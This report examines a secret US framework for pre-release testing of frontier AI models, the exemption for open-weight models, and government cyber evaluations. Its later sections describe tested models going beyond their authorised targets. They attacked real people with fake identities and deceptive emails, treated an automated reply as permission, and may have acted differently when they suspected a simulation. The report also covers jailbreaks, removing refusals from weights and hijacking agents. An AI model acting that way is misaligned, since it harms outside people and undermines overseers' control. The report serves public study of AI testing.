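The 60 days ran out on 1 August. Two days later a White House official told reporters that the framework was complete but would not say what it contained, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. On 4 August the White House went through the text with a larger group, which included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies, according to Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

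The attendees could not scan or photograph the document and have had to rely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop*, an article on the framework's lack of incident reporting. Nearly everything the public knows about the document comes from unnamed people briefed on the meetings, so the details below could be incomplete or slightly wrong, and no outsider can check them against the text.

Axios' sources said that a covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a national-security risk (Axios' *Scoop*, an article on the framework's contents). The executive order, by contrast, mentions only cyber abilities and a classified threshold, and does not distinguish between closed and open models. The framework apparently does not define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". One source summed up the government's message to companies as "you know what I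 mean". OpenAI and Anthropic probably do know which models are meant, but a company whose best model is six months behind theirs might not. Officials could, however, tell that company privately where the classified threshold lies.

The sources also said that during the review the government would keep the model in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and that "employees would be limited from accessing models", as Axios put it. Axios does not specify whose employees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, says the rule seems to apply to the developer's own staff.

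If the rule also covers the company's own employees, it is the most demanding part of the framework. An unreleased model was involved when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The rule would limit that kind of danger during the review. But companies that rely on their newest models for their own research would then have a strong reason to keep the review short or avoid it. If the rule covers only government employees, it is an ordinary precaution against theft and leaks.

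Officials from several parts of the administration would conduct the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testers would then examine roughly what customers would get, including the safeguards. But a company that has already planned its launch will be reluctant to make large changes, and testing this late cannot address the risks the model posed during training.

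Axios' sources also noted that the framework has no process for companies to report publicly when an unreleased model causes real-world harm, as happened in the Hugging Face break-in. The government could be reviewing a model that had already attacked someone's network, and the framework would not require anyone to tell the public. A White House official responded that work with the industry on implementation was continuing.

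### The dispute over secrecy

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Reuters reported that officials worry about military and intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere misusing advanced models. If the government published its benchmark, a developer could train a model to score just under the threshold, and a hostile state could learn which kinds of attack American officials consider feasible. An attacker might also use a detailed report on one model's abilities to work out what to ask that model for.

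Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, makes a related argument for more government testing. He said in November that outside testing firms can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November with the Republican Mike Lawler, would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30. The government can now only advise, but under the bill a company would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before deploying a model, unless the government missed its deadline.

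The security argument supports classifying the benchmark, as the order does. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the framework, which the order leaves unclassified. The White House official who defended the decision to Axios said only that the administration was not going to "broadcast" everything that is unclassified, and did not claim that publication would help an enemy. An attacker would gain little from knowing how long a review lasts, which officials take part or how a hospital qualifies as a trusted partner.

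Critics have focused on this gap. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public cannot work if only the companies know what is in it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, wrote to the White House asking for the text. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told AP that treating model safety as a national-security matter draws attention away from the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

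In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed a compromise. It accepts classified tests but objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners, while cleared federal agencies would keep the final say. The extra step would take time and money, but it would answer many of the complaints without revealing the tests.

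Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that the framework is too strong and calls it a "de facto licensing regime" arranged in private. The handling of GPT-5.6 partly supports his view, since officials had a say over which customers could use it, even though the order they acted under disclaims any licensing power. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put oversight in civilian hands, wants that oversight done in public, where people can question it. She and Thierer presumably disagree about how much regulation AI needs, but neither can cite the framework's text to show whether the administration has created too much or too little.

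Nolan reports that smaller laboratories and the developers of open-weight models fear customers will come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Some of them do not know whether they could submit a model. Others have pointed out that a company outside the framework avoids a review its larger rivals may go through, which could help it catch up. It is hard to say which effect will be larger. Customers can favor reviewed models only if they know which ones the government has reviewed. Companies do not have to disclose that, though one that has come through a review has good reason to advertise it.

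### Launches since June

Two other launches are known to have involved the federal government. Google said on 21 July that it had given officials access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, according to Forlini. In early September Altman said that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and that the process had been "productive". There is no public report that either review moved the launch date or changed the model.

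GPT-5.6 therefore appears to be the only launch since June that the federal government is known to have delayed, because the order against Fable 5 withdrew a model already on sale. The GPT-5.6 delay came before the framework existed, and no delay or change under the finished framework is on record.

The framework may still have had an effect. CBS News pointed out in September that neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even say that one took place. Companies often keep their launch dates private, so a developer could add two weeks for repairs without anyone noticing. The public learned of the GPT-5.6 request because the news site The Information obtained details of a memo in which Altman shared the plans for a limited rollout, and OpenAI then chose to confirm it.

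The public record does not show that the models released since August passed testing. The public does not know how many models companies have submitted or how many exceeded the NSA's threshold. If testers had found a serious flaw in one of the models and the company had released it anyway, the public record could look the same.

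## The exclusion of open-weight models from federal testing

On 4 August 2026, as the White House briefed companies on its new testing framework, officials told them that open-weight models would not go through the voluntary tests. Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, attributed this to two unnamed sources. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy. The exemption is therefore one of the better-sourced parts of a framework that is not public.

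Axios reported that the framework also has a clause exempting open models from all its restrictions after their release. This is a small concession compared with the exemption from testing before release, because nobody can do much about the copies of an open model once it has been released.

### Whether any testing stopped

The exemption for open models applied to a new testing scheme. CAISI had been evaluating open-weight models outside that scheme since at least September 2025, and there is no known report that it stopped in August. It updated its page on one of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3, on 12 August, though the update may have been only a correction.

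The leading American publishers of open weights do not seem to have lost testing agreements either. Reuters cited Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Llama as examples of open models, and neither company was among the five whose agreements CAISI had announced by May. OpenAI, which has published the open-weight model gpt-oss, was among the five. Nothing reported from the August meetings would prevent CAISI from testing a successor to gpt-oss under that agreement. The government had a chance to close an existing gap in testing, and the exemption left it open.

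The pause in CAISI's publications, which officials reportedly ordered in June, was also incomplete. The centre released an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July, according to NIST (2026), and one of Kimi K3, written with UK AISI, six days later. Officials may have made an exception for reports on Chinese models. The administration's 2025 AI plan had asked the Commerce Department to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, according to Reuters' *White House unveils artificial intelligence policy plan* (2025), and unflattering results help a government that wants customers to choose American models. AP found in November that the centre was not publishing its research, so it may have tested other open models later without the public knowing.

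### The reported reversal

The exemption looked provisional from the start. On 5 August, *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, drew on American press reports to say that open-weight models might still face a review if their abilities improved sharply. The same day, the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that officials had told the industry they were considering an expansion to open models. Eight days later the plan seemed firmer. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to bring in open models that reach frontier-level capabilities.

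It is not known whether the White House went through with it, and no decision appears to have become public by early December. On 3 December officials met Meta, Nvidia and other companies that had signed the White House Accord, a voluntary pact on safety controls. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the deadlines officials set for hiring auditors and convening board committees but does not mention open-weight testing. Because the framework is secret, officials could have changed it and told only the companies concerned.

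The exemption may matter less than it sounds, because the framework covers only state-of-the-art models and an open model well below the frontier would fall outside it anyway. The exemption makes a difference only when a developer is about to publish the weights of a model that would otherwise be covered. The threshold for coverage is classified, so nobody outside the government can tell whether any open model has reached it.

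### Why the last chance comes before publication

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall downloaded copies or ensure that its safeguards stay in place. According to UK AISI's July 2026 post *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, this creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse if the model has dangerous abilities.

Someone who has the weights can often remove even a model's trained refusals, for example by "abliteration", a method that edits the weights to suppress them. Users may not need to do this. When DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused one of UK AISI's hacking tasks, it complied after the testers retried a few times. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) records no refusals on ten tasks in which the model had to build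 a working attack step by step. Its refusals seem to depend on whether a request sounds malicious, and an attacker can easily word a request so that it doesn't.

Testing an open model therefore differs from testing a closed one. If a tester finds a flaw in a closed model's filter, the company can fix it before launch or, if necessary, afterwards. An open model's filter hardly matters, so the tester needs to know what the model can do without it. If the model is too capable, the developer can change the training, publish a weaker version, wait while defenders fix their software, or withhold the weights. The developer needs the test result before publication to do any of this, and some of these steps would take much longer than 30 days.

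Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, began offering Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Until it did, the model was available but still under Moonshot's control, so government testing could still have influenced the decision to publish. UK AISI and CAISI released their joint findings on 23 July. TechInformed reported that Moonshot then published the weights, and there is no sign that the assessment affected its decision.

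The findings also gave no obvious reason to stop. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was significantly weaker than the best closed models. In one test, ExploitBench, models try to build the most powerful attack they can from each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

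Another test was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Breaking into it fully takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, but completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The simulation had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for raising an alarm. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. Anyone with suitable hardware can now run the model, and neither institute had a say in its release.

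### Testing without permission

To test GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the published weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It sent nothing to Z.ai, the Chinese company that made the model. Z.ai could not have refused the test or given the testers a better-behaved version than the public one. It is unclear whether Moonshot agreed to the earlier test of K3, which the institutes had to limit because of how the model was hosted.

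CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how it compares such models with closed ones. CAISI (2026) ran nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the benchmarks were not public, so DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained the model on the answers. CAISI then combined the scores with a technique from educational testing, item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability p that the model solves the task is

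p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has an even chance of solving a task if its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

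In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed most like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results had put it level with American models only about two months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. Overstating a model's abilities is mostly a problem for customers, but the discrepancy is still a good reason not to rely on a developer's own choice of tests.

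CAISI also tests how easily outsiders can misuse or hijack a model. Its first study of DeepSeek, in September 2025, found that the company's models lagged behind American ones in security as well as performance. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around refusals), compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were also 12 times more likely to be hijacked, for example by instructions an attacker hid in an email. Open-weight models need not have these faults. OpenAI's gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in the same study, and in 2026 none of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded.

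Results like these can help a bank choose a model. If the bank learns that an agent is easy to hijack, it can buy a different one or limit what the agent can access. The results do much less for people whom an attacker might harm with the model, because a report that the model answers dangerous questions does not deter the attacker. Except for the one on Kimi K3, CAISI's evaluations of Chinese open-weight models came after the models were released.

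CAISI's figures may also understate the danger. CAISI did not test any version of GLM-5.2 modified to remove its refusals, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The exemption is easier to defend if open models are far behind closed ones. The lag between a closed model and an open one of similar ability gives defenders time to use the closed model to find and fix flaws in their systems before attackers can get the same help without safeguards. If the lag is four months, a hospital that takes six months to update its systems will still be exposed when the open model is released.

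Estimates of the lag depend on the model and the task:

| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Tests | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields combined | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Separate cyber skills | 5 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Separate cyber skills | 4 months |
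| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |

For GLM-5.2, CAISI named a closed model of similar ability instead of giving a lag, so its two figures for that model are the time between the two releases. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the lag at four months.

UK AISI estimates the gap between open and closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It tested separate skills with 70 tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need a security expert, and gave each model five attempts at each task. It considers the network attacks weaker evidence because it had fewer of them and because a model can stall through poor planning as well as poor hacking. The 4-to-7-month range also describes the best open model better than the typical one. On "The Last Ones", DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse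 than a closed model released seven months earlier, which was not at the frontier even when it came out.

These figures cover only cyber abilities, and the institute warned against assuming that open models will match the jump that Claude Mythos Preview made in April. If the same lag applied, an open model of that standard would have been expected between August and November 2026. In July, Kimi K3 was still below that standard. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 in the same assessment and 57% for Mythos Preview in CAISI's tests earlier that month.

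Open models can also be much cheaper to run. UK AISI estimated that a long attempt at a network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about seventy attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude, so a weaker model may be good enough.

### The case for leaving open models alone

On the day of the White House meetings, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference in Las Vegas that the administration wanted American open-source AI to become "the preferential adoption by planet Earth". He also argued that any regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. According to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026), the administration believes that open models lower costs, help academic research, and let organisations use AI without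 sending sensitive information to a supplier. American models could also become the world's standard if enough people build on them.

Many people now build on Chinese open-weight models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), citing a congressional study, reports that 60% of the American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different AI models, went to open-weight models in August 2026, most of them Chinese. American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token. The study looked at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, and all three found the Chinese models competitive on performance as well as price. OpenRouter's figures leave out companies that run a model on their own machines. Congress has taken up a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress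 advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

The attack on Hugging Face in July showed another advantage of open models. According to the Manhattan Institute, safeguards on leading closed models blocked the company's requests for help analysing the break-in. Its staff finished the work on their own servers with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model and the only one available to them that did not refuse.

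These are good reasons to want American open models, but they are less clearly reasons to exempt them from testing. If the review is truly voluntary, a company can decline it and lose nothing. The administration's case is stronger if companies feel pressure to accept, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 suggests that they find such requests hard to refuse. A small developer that had to wait a month while a free Chinese rival was already available could lose its customers. Even so, the government could have limited the tests to the most capable open models, as it was reportedly preparing to do by mid-August.

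### The critics

The critics want different things, and some are worried about safety. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that the United States should make safer open models a national priority, partly because users can easily remove the safeguards from existing ones. Nextgov noted that the exemption leaves unclear how the administration will assess the security of a technology it hopes to spread worldwide.

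Others fear that the exemption puts American companies at a disadvantage because their closed models face a review and their Chinese rivals do not. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that the exemption could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said the administration seemed more afraid of a few companies dominating closed AI than of Chinese competition, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. Five Democratic senators raised a similar concern in a letter on 4 August asking Trump to work with Congress on a testing law.

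Including open models in the framework would do little for the second group. It would burden Meta and Nvidia as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, but still not Chinese developers.

### What a voluntary scheme could do about Chinese models

Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for models like Kimi K3. Companies take part because they want to stay on good terms with the US government, and Moonshot, which develops Kimi K3, has little reason to want that. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a scheme that included open models would still leave out the most important ones today.

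Reviewing an American open-weight model before release would still be useful if the model went beyond the Chinese models already available, even though those models are a strong argument against reviewing every American open release. Suppose Nvidia were about to publish a model as good at hacking as Kimi K3. Attackers could already download K3, so Nvidia's model would add little danger, and a delay would mainly hurt Nvidia. If Nvidia's model were instead as good as Mythos Preview, it could give everyone an ability that no Chinese developer had yet published. Testing it before release would then be very useful, and Nvidia would have good reason to cooperate.

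The US government has other ways to deal with Chinese models. Axios reported that the administration had considered letting American companies host them only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department had weighed putting developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would in effect cut off American access without a licence. Such measures could protect companies by keeping them from using a flawed model, but they would not stop a criminal who already has a copy.

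China could itself control the release of Chinese open models. Its standards body has begun drafting rules for how developers release open models and how others reuse them, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Such rules might bind Moonshot and Z.ai in a way no American scheme can. But Xi Jinping has also encouraged open source without conditions, and the rules might be meant more to serve China's own interests than to protect foreign networks.

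Just Security published an argument for a single set of tests for all models, open or closed, American or foreign. NIST already has the authority to write such standards but cannot make them binding. The Manhattan Institute suggests giving American laboratories protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, they would regularly publish capable open-weight models after the models passed independent risk evaluations. That would give American developers something in exchange for waiting for evaluations, which the White House framework does not obviously do.

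### What developers check for themselves

Without a government test, the developer alone decides what to check before it publishes the weights.

Z.ai published coding results for GLM-5.2 and claimed that it was the strongest open model for coding. CAISI noted that the company had reported no benchmark results for cyber abilities, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. Z.ai may have run such tests and kept the results private. But a customer who relied on its published figures would not have known that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for hacking when it came out. Outsiders could learn this only by downloading and testing the model after its weights were available to everyone.

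Companies that use the models do some of the checking. DoorDash told the congressional investigators that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, verifies the model files and uses several overlapping guardrails. These sensible precautions protect DoorDash and its customers, but they do not affect what anyone else does with the same weights.

In April, Meta decided not to publish the weights of Muse Spark. This is the closest any American developer has come in 2026 to withholding an open release on safety grounds, but outsiders cannot verify the reason Meta gave. Meta and Nvidia have since agreed, as signatories of the White House Accord, to hire an external auditor by the end of December to monitor the safety of their models. An auditor could examine an open-weight model before publication if the company gives it access in time.

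## What government testers found and what companies changed

The delay to GPT-5.6 began with a request from White House officials, not a test result. But testing can be useful even when it doesn't delay a launch, because a tester may find a fault that the company then fixes. UK AISI has also published some of the most detailed outside evidence of what the leading closed models can do.

### What the testers receive

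Companies often give the institutes access to a model before releasing it to customers. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, and in 2025 CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the early access helped CAISI's staff understand the system's design before they attacked the released version.

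UK AISI has also run its cyber tests with the model's classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and answers, switched off. In a statement quoted by CyberScoop, a security news site, the institute said this was standard in its cyber testing and stressed that the public does not get models in this condition. Such a test can show what a model is able to do, or might try to do unasked, but not how often the filters would have stopped it. A company needs to know both before it decides on a release.

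Testers learn more if they can read the model's chain of thought, the notes it writes for itself while working on a task. UK AISI evidently could read Astra's, because its findings describe what the model wrote there. Apollo Research, a private evaluation group, had three days with a nearly final version of Astra and could read the chain of thought on two of them, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Apollo could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 for some comparisons.

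Time and computing power also limit what a tester can find. UK AISI let Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens per attempt in its network tests, and the model was still making progress at that limit. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours for each success in the institute's hardest test. A tester with only three days, as Apollo had, could run many such attempts in parallel but would have little time to study the results, change the test and run it again.

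What the institutes have published is the best guide to what companies let them disclose. In late 2024 UK AISI reported on pre-release tests it had run jointly with its American counterpart on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In 2026 it published detailed and sometimes unflattering results for named closed models, while officials had reportedly paused CAISI's reports. But UK AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra's behaviour came out 25 days after the rollout began, and its report on GPT-6.2 Astra came out two weeks after that model went on sale, so both were too late for anyone to use in arguing for a later launch.

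### Simulated attacks on company networks

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, covers two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, the model has to find a weakness in a system and use it to retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

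Such tasks test one skill at a time, while a real attack takes many steps on many machines. To test whether a model can carry out a whole attack, the institute uses The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on which Kimi K3 later reached step 17 on average. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates a site with industrial equipment. It got stuck in the site's ordinary office systems, so the failure provides little evidence of how well it could attack the equipment itself.

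In May UK AISI reported that a newer version of the same model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. A test result can therefore go out of date even if the company announces no new model. If a company submits an early version and keeps training it, the testers may understate the capabilities of the version customers will get.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was by then about as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It scored 71.4% on expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, or 3 of 10 by the institute's count in May. Despite these similar results, Anthropic kept its model from the public, while OpenAI launched GPT-5.5.

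Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* recounts that some sceptics took GPT-5.5's uneventful launch as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. The launch is a fair reason to question whether Anthropic had to restrict its model. It is weaker evidence about what the models can do, because customers only get them with the filters on.

UK AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on network security, helped review the design. Zero Energy had stronger defences than the institute's earlier networks and, unlike them, no planted route for the attacker. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

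GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on its first attempt. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median time was 15.4 hours and the median cost was $168. The table gives the main results on all three networks. The counts for Zero Energy come from Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Simulated network | Model | Complete attacks |
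|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview (newer version, May) | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 (May count) | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview (April) | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview (newer version, May) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

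The Zero Energy result should be discounted somewhat. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that nobody was watching the network for intruders, and that the institute had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation. A set-up error also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking through the outer ones. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported. However, the institute believes the models can probably do more than it measured, and an attacker with a bigger budget or some expertise might get better results.

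OpenAI responded that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that GPT-6.2 Astra had launched with tighter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. That is a reasonable answer to a test run with the filters off, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI tightened the safeguards because of the test or had already planned to.

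### Attacks that nobody requested

Zero Energy measured how well a model attacks when someone tells it to. A mishap in July led UK AISI to study what models attack without being told to.

The institute was comparing a new simulated network with an older one, using seven models in 122 runs. It had left the internet connected so that the models could download tools, and the instructions named the systems they were allowed to attack. Some models still targeted real people, creating fake identities on GitHub (a site where programmers share code), sending deceptive emails and trying to manipulate the maintainers of software projects, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI disclosed that UK AISI told it about the incident on 3 August, nine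 days after the evaluation had begun.

The institute based a new test for GPT-6 Astra on incidents like this one. The test was designed to detect supply-chain attacks, in which someone slips malicious code into software that other people rely on. The institute gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and an internet connection that seemed to have been left on by accident. The connection was simulated, with other AI models generating every response, so Astra could not reach a real system.

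UK AISI published its findings on 28 September. With the cyber classifiers off, Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

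Astra often requested permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had written in its notes that the reply was automated. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks, but people use agents largely to avoid having to answer questions.

Astra often considered that the test environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had recognised the test as a simulation, the result would be much weaker evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. UK AISI acknowledged this problem, but pointed out that in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly called parts of a real environment simulated before they acted outside their permitted limits.

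### What OpenAI knew when it released Astra

OpenAI began the rollout and published the system card on 3 September. The card includes UK AISI's early findings, so OpenAI knew about the behaviour by then at the latest. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the institute ruled out the internet more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. This result is useful to customers because they can easily write clearer instructions, though these did not eliminate the behaviour.

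The 29.2% figure is not in OpenAI's card. The two rates cannot come from the same count. UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card, so the higher figure may come from later runs. There is no public record of when OpenAI first saw that figure.

Knowing this earlier might not have changed the decision to release Astra. OpenAI released it despite the 12% result, and its case for release rested partly on filters and monitoring that the institute's test left out. However, the card described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it stays closer to what its users and developers intend, while OpenAI's summary of the institute's findings gave no rate for Sol. Paying ChatGPT users were due to get Astra within days, according to The Next Web (2026). They could read about the 12% result on launch day, but the institute did not report until 28 September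 that Sol had carried out such attacks far less often.

OpenAI had evidence for its claim. It had replayed more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff and found 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by Sol. Gooding pointed out in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that in one of OpenAI's tests, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. She also criticised the launch announcement for leaving out UK AISI's findings.

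Both sets of results could be right, since Astra may behave better than Sol in everyday work but worse when it is stuck on a hard hacking task. The LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* offers the less charitable explanation that OpenAI trained away the misbehaviour it knew about without fixing the underlying problem. UK AISI's result fits that explanation but does not establish it. The result does show why outside testing is useful, because Astra had looked better in OpenAI's own tests.

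OpenAI did launch Astra with new protection against this sort of behaviour. A monitoring system reads the model's chain of thought and actions, and can pause a conversation that looks dangerous. However, OpenAI said it added this safeguard because of its own experience using Astra internally, and did not mention UK AISI's test as a reason. It also warned that the monitor could miss misbehaviour or intervene too late.

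### Faults that companies repaired

The best-documented repair dates from 2025. That July, a CAISI team found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had not known about. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where that user had logged in.

CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent itself, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. The testers might never have found the flaws without expertise in conventional security, or might have dismissed them without expertise in AI.

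OpenAI described "rapid feedback loops" for fixing such faults. The CAISI team attacked the released product, so its findings apparently came too late to delay the launch. The fix protected people who were already using the agent.

In the joint work, UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against misuse, including help with biological weapons. Its testers would look for a way around the safeguards, OpenAI would strengthen them, and the testers would try again. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a secondary summary of OpenAI's account, lists improvements to monitoring, product settings and the enforcement of OpenAI's rules. Anthropic has worked with UK AISI in a similar way. In September 2025, UK AISI published a post on its voluntary collaborations with both companies to make their models more secure.

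The testing seems to have been worthwhile. In December 2025 the British government reported that testers at its AI Security Institute now needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, up from minutes with the previous generation of models. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement, but it does not separate the institute's contribution from work the companies would have done anyway. Protection still varied between companies, and the testers could get around some safeguards on every system they tried.

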